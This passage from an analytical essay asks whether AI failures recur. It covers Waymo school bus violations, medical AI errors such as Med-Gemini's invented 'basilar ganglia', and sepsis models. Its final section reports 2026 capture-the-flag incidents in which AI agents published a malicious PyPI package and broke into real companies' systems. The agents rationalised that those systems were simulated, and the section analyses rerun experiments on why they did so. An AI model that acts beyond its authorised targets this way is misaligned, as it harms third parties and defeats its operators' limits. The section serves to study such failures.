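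The same filing calls the event a "singular incident". Whether such an event recurs depends on how far the fleet drives. By October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A fleet of that size with Cruise's defect would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on the day it arrived at the estimate, although it also cited a recent decision by California's vehicle regulator and the need to regain public trust.

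Cruise had combined records and simulation earlier that year, after one of its cars rear-ended an articulated bus at about 10 mph. The front half of the bus had disappeared from the car's view, and the software predicted that the back half would follow the path calculated for the front. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* describes how engineers updated the fleet within two days but kept investigating whether the problem was "more widespread or isolated".

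Cruise found no other collision of this kind in over a million driverless miles. That is weak evidence, because a single collision in a million miles leaves the true rate very uncertain. The cars also met such buses every day without hitting them, which is stronger evidence. In simulations, a repeat was very unlikely even under very similar conditions, because the crash had required a particular combination of positions, speed and timing. If the simulations were accurate, only a tiny range of conditions would cause the failure. Cruise recalled the software anyway because it thought the performance in that situation was not good enough.

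### School buses: a rising rate and its cause

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the folding sign used to stop traffic while children get on or off. Waymo noticed the event through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. The company later recognised it as the first known case of a new defect, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

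The rate of such events showed a pattern. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed an increase in how often its cars passed school buses with extended stop arms, and found one cause. The software had long included features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. It then sometimes treated a car stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved on.

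The older features had not caused this problem until the new predictions began to trigger them. A counterfactual replay could test this explanation by rerunning one of the encounters with only the old prediction method restored. If the car then stayed where it was, the interaction between the new predictions and the older features would very probably be the cause. Waymo reports a "successful validation" of its update but does not say which encounters it reran, how often the failure returned or how much the rate had risen.

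NHTSA suspected a pattern after a single event. On October 17, it opened an investigation because of a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it near students who were getting off. The Atlanta incident happened on September 22, the same date as the event Waymo's monitoring had found, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA says they were the same event. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

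The mileage gives only limited support to that judgment, because if the behaviour began with the August release, almost none of the 100 million miles could have included it. A stronger reason is that a car can pass a bus without anyone filming it, so one publicised case suggests several unpublicised ones. NHTSA had also discussed the incident with Waymo and may have learned more than it published.

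Waymo updated 3,067 cars between November 5 and November 17 and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of no collisions but attributed 12 citations between September 25 and November 14 to the defect. The update also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a large drop in violations would not have confirmed Waymo's explanation.

### Violations before and after

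The update did not end the violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17. That explanation is less likely for later cases. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on December 19, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane past a bus while a child was preparing to cross.

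The Austin and Atlanta figures below come from Blad and from *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a message to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office.

| Who counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 citations attributed to the defect |
| Austin school district | School year up to November 24, 2025 | 19 violations |
| Austin school district | School year up to late January 2026 | 23 violations |
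| Atlanta schools | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 violations |

The difference between Austin's 19 and Waymo's 12 doesn't show that seven violations had another cause, because a violation doesn't always lead to a citation and Waymo did not say which cities its 12 came from.

The Atlanta count is more informative because it begins in May, about three months before the release that Waymo recalled. If a Waymo car illegally passed a bus in May, the interaction with the new prediction method can't have been the cause. According to Waymo, its engineers were studying an increase in the rate of violations, which also suggests that some happened before that release. Nobody has published the causes of the earlier violations.

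### A different cause in January

The clearest evidence of a second cause is an event in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026, described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who can advise the car. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

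At first, this car did what the update was meant to ensure, and it moved only after a person gave it false information. The defect described in the recall therefore does not explain the event. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the public evidence suggests that illegal bus passing has at least two causes.

Investigators could separately test whether the assistant's answer was a one-off with something like a rerun, showing the same images and question to 50 other assistants. If 49 answered correctly, the first assistant probably made an isolated mistake. If 20 answered wrongly, the images or the wording would be a likely cause, and the failure would recur with other staff. The NTSB's preliminary account does not mention such a test. Even if the mistake was isolated, it revealed a lasting weakness in the system, because one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the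 bus.

Whether the January event counts as a recurrence depends on which mitigation is being considered. Changing how the car weighs a stopped bus against a blocked one would not have prevented it, so for Waymo's engineers it was a different failure. Austin had asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, which would have prevented both kinds of failure, whatever their causes, but Waymo declined. In 2026, according to NHTSA, the company did limit freeway driving while it developed a fix for another software fault, which could send cars into closed construction zones at speed.

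### Did the update fail?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, Reuters reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which adds that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

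The weekly rate of incidents could have fallen after the update even if most incidents came after it, because the later period was longer. The recalled release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished the update. If NHTSA's count ran until it opened the query, the later period contained roughly 35 school weeks. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the update. If only 60% did, the weekly rate fell by about 60%. This assumes that the number of bus encounters per week and the chance of somebody reporting a violation stayed the same, which is doubtful after so much publicity.

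So the update may have removed most of the failures, but it can't have removed all of them. The public counts would have made the update look more effective, because 19 of Austin's 23 violations were on record by November 24. NHTSA probably had many incidents from later months, other places or Waymo's own records.

The NTSB added another Austin violation, on March 25, 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Waymo told reporters in November that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. If that record is complete, it is quite good evidence of a lower rate. Austin alone had recorded four more violations in the two months before late January, and at that rate there would have been about ten in the five or so school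 months from April to early November. But police don't cite every violation, and the cars could have met fewer stopped buses.

Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, and five other vehicles passed the Austin bus on January 12. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before it decided on the recall. The comparison helps in judging how much risk the cars add, but a car can outperform people on average and still have a defect that makes it fail repeatedly.

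In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final NTSB report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026. To determine whether the original defect returned, the NTSB or NHTSA would have to sort the later incidents by cause and software version. For example, if all of them involved wrong answers from remote assistants, the update could have completely fixed the defect it targeted even though cars still drove past school buses.

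## Medical AI: when one wrong output can be tested

Doctors were judging single cases long before hospitals used AI. When a patient develops a rash after starting a drug, the doctor has to decide whether the drug caused it, often with no second patient for comparison. Traditionally, the doctor stops the drug to see whether the rash clears, and sometimes restarts it to see whether the rash returns.

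### Stopping and restarting a drug

Medical researchers usually treat single case reports as weak evidence that larger studies must confirm. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a few kinds of report are convincing on their own. One is a kidney stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene, which could not have formed without the drug. A stone with only a little triamterene proves much less, since the drug may have settled on an existing stone. Another is an injury in a telltale place, such as a mouth ulcer where aspirin was applied. A third is a reaction that a test can reproduce, for example by putting the drug and a placebo on the skin and exposing only some of the patches to ultraviolet light. The last is an infection with the same organism that doctors find in the product given to the patient.

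The evidence in these cases comes from traces of how the harm happened, not from a count of patients. The log of the 2018 Tempe crash was convincing for the same reason. But Aronson and Hauben say that measuring the risk takes separate studies. A triamterene stone proves that the drug can form stones, not how often it does.

Stopping a drug resembles a counterfactual replay with the suspected cause removed. Restarting it is more like rerunning the incident, because it puts the cause back. Rashes can come and go by themselves, so the restart needs a control. Aronson and Hauben say the result is stronger if the patient doesn't know when the drug has restarted, or if the doctor compares it with a placebo. Suppose a patient takes the drug for three weeks and a placebo for three others, in random order, and has a rash in all three drug weeks but in none of the placebo weeks. If the drug had no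 effect, the three rash weeks would match the drug weeks only one time in 20.

A patient, however, has no saved state to restore. By the time the drug is restarted, the illness may have improved, the patient may be taking other medicines, and the first reaction may have changed how the body responds to the second. Restarting the drug can also be dangerous. *Itraconazole-Associated Fixed Drug Eruption in a Patient With Allergic Bronchopulmonary Aspergillosis* describes a skin reaction that improved after the patient stopped taking an antifungal drug. The report grades the drug as the "probable" cause and recommends avoiding it permanently, which rules out a restart. The World Health Organization's scale also allows a reaction to be graded without a restart. According to *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a reaction is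 "probable" if the timing fits and nothing else explains it, and "possible" if something else could.

When a fixed image model makes an error, such as the missed tumour described earlier, rerunning it on the same scan is harmless but shows very little. Investigators can learn more by running the model on thousands of other stored scans. Doctors can't test a suspect drug this way, because they may not give it to healthy people to see who else gets a rash. The extra cases are especially important for AI. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) point out in *The medical algorithmic audit* that a drug has the same chemical structure for every patient, whereas an AI system is acutely sensitive to differences in patients' data, including differences that have nothing to do with disease.

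### An infarct in a part of the brain that doesn't exist

In May 2024, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a collection of AI models for medical images and records. The research paper included an example in which the system reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a head scan. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem, but there are no basilar ganglia.

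The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) describes how the neurologist Bryan Moore reported the error. Google employees called it a typo, and the company changed the word in its blog post without saying so. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original output and said in a new caption that Med-Gemini had learned a common transcription error from its training data and that the meaning of the report was unchanged.

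Some medical professionals disagreed. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the hospital group Providence, called such errors "super dangerous". Doctors typically treat a problem in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo.

If Google's explanation is right, the defect would still be systematic, because a model that learned the wrong word from its training data will probably write it again in some share of its reports on the basal ganglia. Google is in effect claiming that the defect is harmless. The critics suspect something worse, such as a model that confuses the two structures or makes up terms more generally.

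These explanations predict different failures in other cases. If the model has only learned a misspelling, the wrong word should appear in reports on the basal ganglia that are otherwise correct. If it confuses the structures, it should also put some findings in the wrong place, for example by reporting a blocked basilar artery as damage to the ganglia. Google could run the model on a few hundred scans with confirmed damage in one place or the other, and search the training data for the phrase. In its public replies, Google does not say how often the error occurs in either the model's reports or the training data.

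The Verge also reports on tests of a related model, MedGemma, which Google released in 2025. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, showed it an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. When the question included the patient's age and gender, MedGemma identified the problem. When Gichoya only asked what it saw in the X-ray, it described a normal adult chest. On another X-ray, showing gas under the diaphragm, MedGemma answered correctly at first but invented several diagnoses when the wording of the question changed slightly.

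These tests show that a correct answer from MedGemma doesn't guarantee another correct answer about the same image. They don't show that the wording caused the difference, because The Verge describes only one answer to each version of the question. If the model were right half the time regardless of the wording, asking each version once would produce one right and one wrong answer half the time. Asking each version ten times would separate the effect of the wording from random variation. The tests also don't settle the dispute about "basilar ganglia", which concerned a different model and a different kind of mistake.

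The Med-Gemini paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the error. Companies and hospitals often rely on doctors to catch a model's mistakes. This case shows that medical review can miss even an error that is detectable without a follow-up scan, so other instances may have gone unnoticed.

### An audit that starts from the errors

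When a model has made several errors, an auditor can look for what they have in common. Liu and colleagues distinguish an error, which may happen only once, from a "failure mode", a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. They also count a correct answer as an error if the model reached it by a flawed method, such as using the X-ray shortcuts described earlier, because this indicates a high risk of future errors.

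The medical algorithmic audit adapts a method that Raji and colleagues developed for AI in general. The auditors define what the system is for, list the ways it could fail, rank them by severity and likelihood, and collect relevant data and documents. Then they test the system. A reviewer examines every known false alarm and missed case for shared features and surprising mistakes, ideally alongside cases the system got right. The auditors also calculate error rates for different groups of patients and, if possible, try to provoke failures by altering the inputs. A hospital can do much of this without the model's weights, as long as the developer lets it submit new cases and see the outputs.

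*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes such an audit of a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The researchers had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The main test used 200 images with fractures and 200 without, all from other patients at the same hospital. They determined which hips were broken by combining X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up.

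The network scored 0.994 on the AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for probes, and five radiologists scored 0.969. In 400 images, the network missed nine fractures and gave one false alarm.

A radiologist then examined all the errors and noticed that unusual-looking bones were overrepresented. The researchers searched the 400 images again and found six such cases, with either severe deformities at the top of the thigh bone or Paget's disease, which changes the bone's structure. The network's error rate was 50% in these six, compared with 2.5% overall.

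If the ten errors had fallen on images at random, three or more would have landed in a given group of six only about once in 4,600 tries. But the radiologist noticed this group because of the errors. If 100 equally rare features could have caught the radiologist's attention, the chance that at least one would have three or more errors among its six images is about 2%. Three errors in six cases are also compatible with a true error rate from 12% to 88%.

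The researchers present the finding as exploratory, and Liu and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a larger sample. Even 30 new images of abnormal bones would help a lot, because the network should make about one error on them if it handles them like any others, and about 15 if the 50% rate is right.

One missed fracture didn't fit any group. The broken bone was clearly out of place, and a human would have seen it easily. Saliency maps suggested that the network relied on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, which normally forms part of a smooth curve called Shenton's line. In this image, the displaced pieces formed a plausible curve, which may be why the network classified the hip as intact. The researchers say that little can be determined from a single error. The obvious next step would be to test the network on other displaced fractures whose pieces line up in this way.

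The most serious problem appeared when the researchers tested the network on 81 images from Stanford University's medical center. They had set the network's threshold for reporting a fracture at 0.62.

| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Fractures detected | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Healthy hips correctly cleared | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

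The network still ranked Stanford's fractures above nearly all its healthy hips, so the AUC hardly changed. But the scores were much lower than in Adelaide, and a quarter of the fractures fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold restored the detection rate but caused more false alarms. The researchers chose the new threshold using the same 81 images, so it would probably do a little worse on other images.

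One missed fracture at Stanford would be only moderate evidence of a problem with the network's threshold, rather than an unusually difficult image. A miss was 5.6 times as likely at Stanford's detection rate as at Adelaide's (25% against 4.5%). A doctor who saw the miss could easily test for a threshold problem by checking the network's scores for the hospital's last 20 or 30 confirmed fractures.

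### Sepsis alerts: errors that only a cohort reveals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis by regularly calculating a score from each patient's records. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model. A missed case is hard to recognise as a failure because a low score may have been reasonable given what the records contained at the time.

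*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) measured the extent of the problem across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Choosing 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases.

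One missed patient could not have revealed this. A good model might miss 20% of sepsis cases, so a single miss is only about three times as likely with the Michigan model as with the good one. But a hospital could have become suspicious after checking ten consecutive sepsis patients, rather than 38,455 stays. Seven misses among those ten would have been over 300 times as likely with the Michigan model as with the good one. The patients need to be consecutive because doctors are more likely to remember and report the misses.

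The result also depends on the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Later research suggested a cause for the poor performance. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the same university, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They varied which of the model's predictions they counted. The last row of the table leaves out all predictions made after a doctor first ordered antibiotics, fluids or one of two tests for suspected sepsis.

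| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases detected | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the alerts were no better than choosing patients at random. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles* (Becker's) reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the model's data indirectly encoded the doctors' own suspicions. Epic replied that other organisations had published positive results with the same model in different clinical settings. An earlier cutoff also gives the model less information about each patient, so reliance on doctors' orders may not explain the whole decline.

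An investigator could test Wiens's explanation on a single patient. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so they could delete the antibiotic order from the patient's record and recalculate the score. If the score fell below the alert threshold, the alert had depended on a doctor's decision to treat. Repeating this for 100 alerts would show how common the problem was.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version was better at all four systems. It also lost little accuracy when the researchers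 counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to recognise sepsis. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the old version.

The new version's reliability varies by hospital system. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one system would need an alert threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37. The hip-fracture network at Stanford had a similar problem. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable then. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If the model misses such a patient, the failure will recur with others who arrive in the same condition.

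Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing the scores to doctors. Using three standard definitions, they counted 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases of sepsis in the same visits, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A low score for one patient can be a failure under one definition and a correct result under another, so an investigator has to choose the definition before counting recurrences.

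### What reports to the regulator add

Hospitals and companies also report problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI. Only 115, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have had nothing to do with AI, but some reports contain too little detail to tell.

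Reports that describe the same failure may stem from different problems. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data. If Medtronic is right, what looked like a pattern of missed rhythms was a single miss, but outsiders can't check this because the company declined to explain each case fully.

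Recalls involve more investigation than individual reports do. Reuters cites a research letter from August 2025 that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that defects in AI devices are often found early, although a recall may not involve the AI part of the device.

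Reuters reported on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, its seller, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning. By then, TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 more. The reports describe at least ten injured people, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

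Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits.

Going from eight reports in three years to 100 in about four is a ninefold rise in the yearly rate, far too large to be chance. But it could have causes other than a defect in the AI. If surgeons did nine times as many operations with TruDi each year, the failure rate per operation would not have changed. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one event. The agency warns that reports alone can't establish what caused an injury.

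Other software changes could have caused some of the rise too. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a fault in software version 2.3.1. When surgeons used it with certain curettes (scraping instruments), the screen showed the instrument's tip in the wrong place. The recall covered 141 units, and Acclarent told customers not to use the combination until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI.

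That fault is a clear example of a systematic defect, triggered by a known software version and a known instrument. It also shows why comparing reports from before and after 2021 can't isolate the effect of the AI. Any reports caused by this fault would count against the AI even if the AI wasn't part of the faulty change. But the recall doesn't obviously explain the two strokes, because both lawsuits concern operations in which the surgeon used a balloon to widen a sinus opening.

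An experiment could test the device more directly than reports can. Engineers could place instruments at known positions in a plastic model of a head and measure how far the displayed position is from the real one. They could do this with the old software, with the new software and, if possible, with only the AI features switched off. Because the test would only re-enact an operation, finding no error would not rule out one that depended on a particular patient's anatomy. A consistent error of several millimetres would be strong evidence that the problem could recur in real operations.

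### How treatment and missing diagnoses hide recurrences

After a medical AI system fails once, a hospital may see no further failures because it can't recognise them. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals often don't routinely collect the correct diagnosis for every case where they use AI. In the hip-fracture audit, the researchers did not score how easily staff could detect each kind of failure, because most would have been hard to detect in the existing workflow.

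Hospitals discover a biased sample of a model's errors. If the model reports a fracture that isn't there, a doctor will probably order another scan and find the mistake. But if it misses a real fracture, the patient may go home, and the hospital will learn of the error only if that patient comes back.

Doctors' corrections also keep failures out of the record. Suppose a model misses 100 fractures in a year, radiologists notice 90 of them on the same images, and six of the other ten patients return to the hospital. A search for returning patients with missed fractures will find only those six. If the model misses 100 again the next year, but the radiologists trust it more and notice only 80, the same search will find about 12. The model will seem twice as bad, although only the radiologists' behaviour has changed.

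For sepsis, treatment affects the diagnosis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both overlook a patient with sepsis, the patient doesn't meet that definition, and the model's low score counts as correct. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to look right. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. Running a model without showing anyone the scores, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids this effect, but patients whom both the model and the doctors overlook are still counted as not having sepsis.

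An alert can come before the recorded onset of sepsis and still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the same definition of sepsis. Most evaluations would count an alert two hours before that point as early, but it would come five hours after clinicians, on average, would have started antibiotics.

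Hospitals can recover some of this information by keeping the model's original output. A radiologist who changes "basilar" to "basal" before signing a report fixes the error, but if the hospital saves only the signed version, nobody can later count how often the model made it. Comparing drafts with signed reports would reveal such corrections. To find errors the radiologists also missed, the hospital would have to get other doctors to reread a random sample of the scans passed as normal, or wait for later scans and operations to show what was there.

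## Language-model agents: the 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

Companies use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well a model can hack. The tester describes a fictional scenario and assigns a target machine, which the model must break into to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Mythos 5 was working on one of these exercises when it uploaded its malicious package to PyPI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of that incident and three similar ones. Its investigators had rerun the models' decisions, changed the evidence the models saw, read their activations, searched old records and built re-enactments, so readers can compare these methods on the same failures.

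### Four incidents, seven runs

The same outside company, Irregular, built all the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

- Claude Mythos 5 published the PyPI package, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 affected systems to enter a security company's live database.
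- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, decided after long deliberation that it was a replica, and broke into an outside organisation's system. Later it recognised a real company and stopped.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target, so it attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It did this in four separate runs.
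- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic has not yet investigated this incident as closely as the others.

The four Opus 4.7 runs repeated the failure without anyone trying to reproduce it. They would be more informative if Anthropic had reported in how many other runs of that exercise the model did not attack the company. The runs also may not have been independent. During the attack, the model found user accounts whose names suggested a hacking exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. Such accounts could have helped convince the model in a later run that the company was part of the exercise.

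In at least three of the incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it stopped making progress on its assigned target. The blocked task was therefore probably part of the trigger, along with the open connection.

### Why the first account changed

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026, a week after it began its review. The report described the three incidents known at the time as closer to an operational failure, partly because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had recognised that its target was real and continued, while the newest, the research model, had stopped. Anthropic warned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish a trend, but still considered the research model's stopping a reason for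 cautious optimism.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It now saw biased reasoning and recklessness in Mythos 5 and, to varying degrees, in the other incidents, and it had seen milder forms of both in earlier tests. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked together or tried to hide what they had done.

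An investigator can test the two accounts by giving the model clearer signs that its surroundings are real. If the model was honestly mistaken about them, it should then act differently. If its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, it may change what it says but still act the same way.

### Rerunning the decisions

The research model's decision to stop was unusual. Anthropic repeatedly restarted the run from the point where the model had recognised the real company and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these reruns. A single good outcome can mislead an investigator just as a single failure can, and this run had attracted attention because the model stopped.

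The 5.5% applies only to those ten actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

These reruns may also have been unrealistic, because a Claude model invented the outside systems' responses. A real company's systems might have kept producing signs that they were real. If the invented responses contained fewer such signs, the reruns would understate how often the model would have stopped.

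The research model reached its false conclusion much more consistently than it decided to stop. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the model tested whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation. The mistake was therefore systematic in that situation. The recurrence rate does not explain the mistake, however, because an honest misreading of confusing evidence could recur as often as a biased one.

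For Mythos 5, the recurrence rate depends on what the investigator counts. Two experiments started from the moment the model committed to the PyPI upload. One followed the model for five turns (steps of reasoning and action) and found a rate of actions outside the test environment of about 45%. The other followed it for only one turn, and the model went ahead about 77% of the time. Given the different lengths, the experiments evidently measured different things, but both rates are high enough to rule out a freak decision.

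### Changing the evidence

At that same moment, Anthropic added signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but its actions hardly changed. In one rerun, it wrote that the package registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

The model responded much better to an explicit statement in the output that the system was on the public internet and not part of a simulation. With that statement, it never completed the upload by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

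The timing of an instruction also mattered. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message naming the only systems it was allowed to touch came immediately before the decision, 40% of the time when the same message came three turns earlier, and never when there was no message. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction, and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

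This result casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. Such a prompt would have come dozens or even thousands of actions before the decisions that mattered. It might still have worked by preventing the plan from forming, but the experiment did not test this.

The research model's decision to stop did depend on the evidence. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the stopping rate fell from 5.5% to zero. The investigators also inserted sentences at the start of the model's reasoning. The model always stopped after a sentence stating that the situation was real, and never after one stating that it was simulated. A neutral sentence produced a stopping rate of 14%, which suggests that inserting any text may make the model more likely to stop. This rate is the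 right baseline for the other two sentences because it controls for the effect of inserting text.

When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, the model quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This supports the idea that part of the trigger was an impossible task that the model could not quit. It also fits the behavior of the early Opus 4.6, which broke into an outside machine only after its attempts to quit had failed.

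Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, so different evidence mattered to its decision. Anthropic reran that decision under four conditions.

| What the model saw | Reruns with any action against the real company | Reruns in which it went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| The original record | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system denying permission | 23% | 2% |
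| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. With that many reruns, a true rate of up to about 6% could still have produced the zero. The difference between the second and third conditions is far too large to be chance. Proof that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, while a notice about permission prevented most of its attacks. Training the model only to recognise real systems would therefore not have fixed this failure.

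Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in all these experiments. The model starts each rerun with a long record of its own earlier behaviour, so some of the misconduct may just continue what is in that record.

### Showing the evidence out of context and asking questions

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed each output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the system was real. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% in the period when it was actively considering the question.

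The gap is evidence of bias, but it probably overstates the bias's size. The investigators asked the fresh copies directly whether the output looked real, while the original model's comments on the subject were unprompted. The original model also had a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, because its instructions described one. A fairer comparison would give the fresh copies those instructions too.

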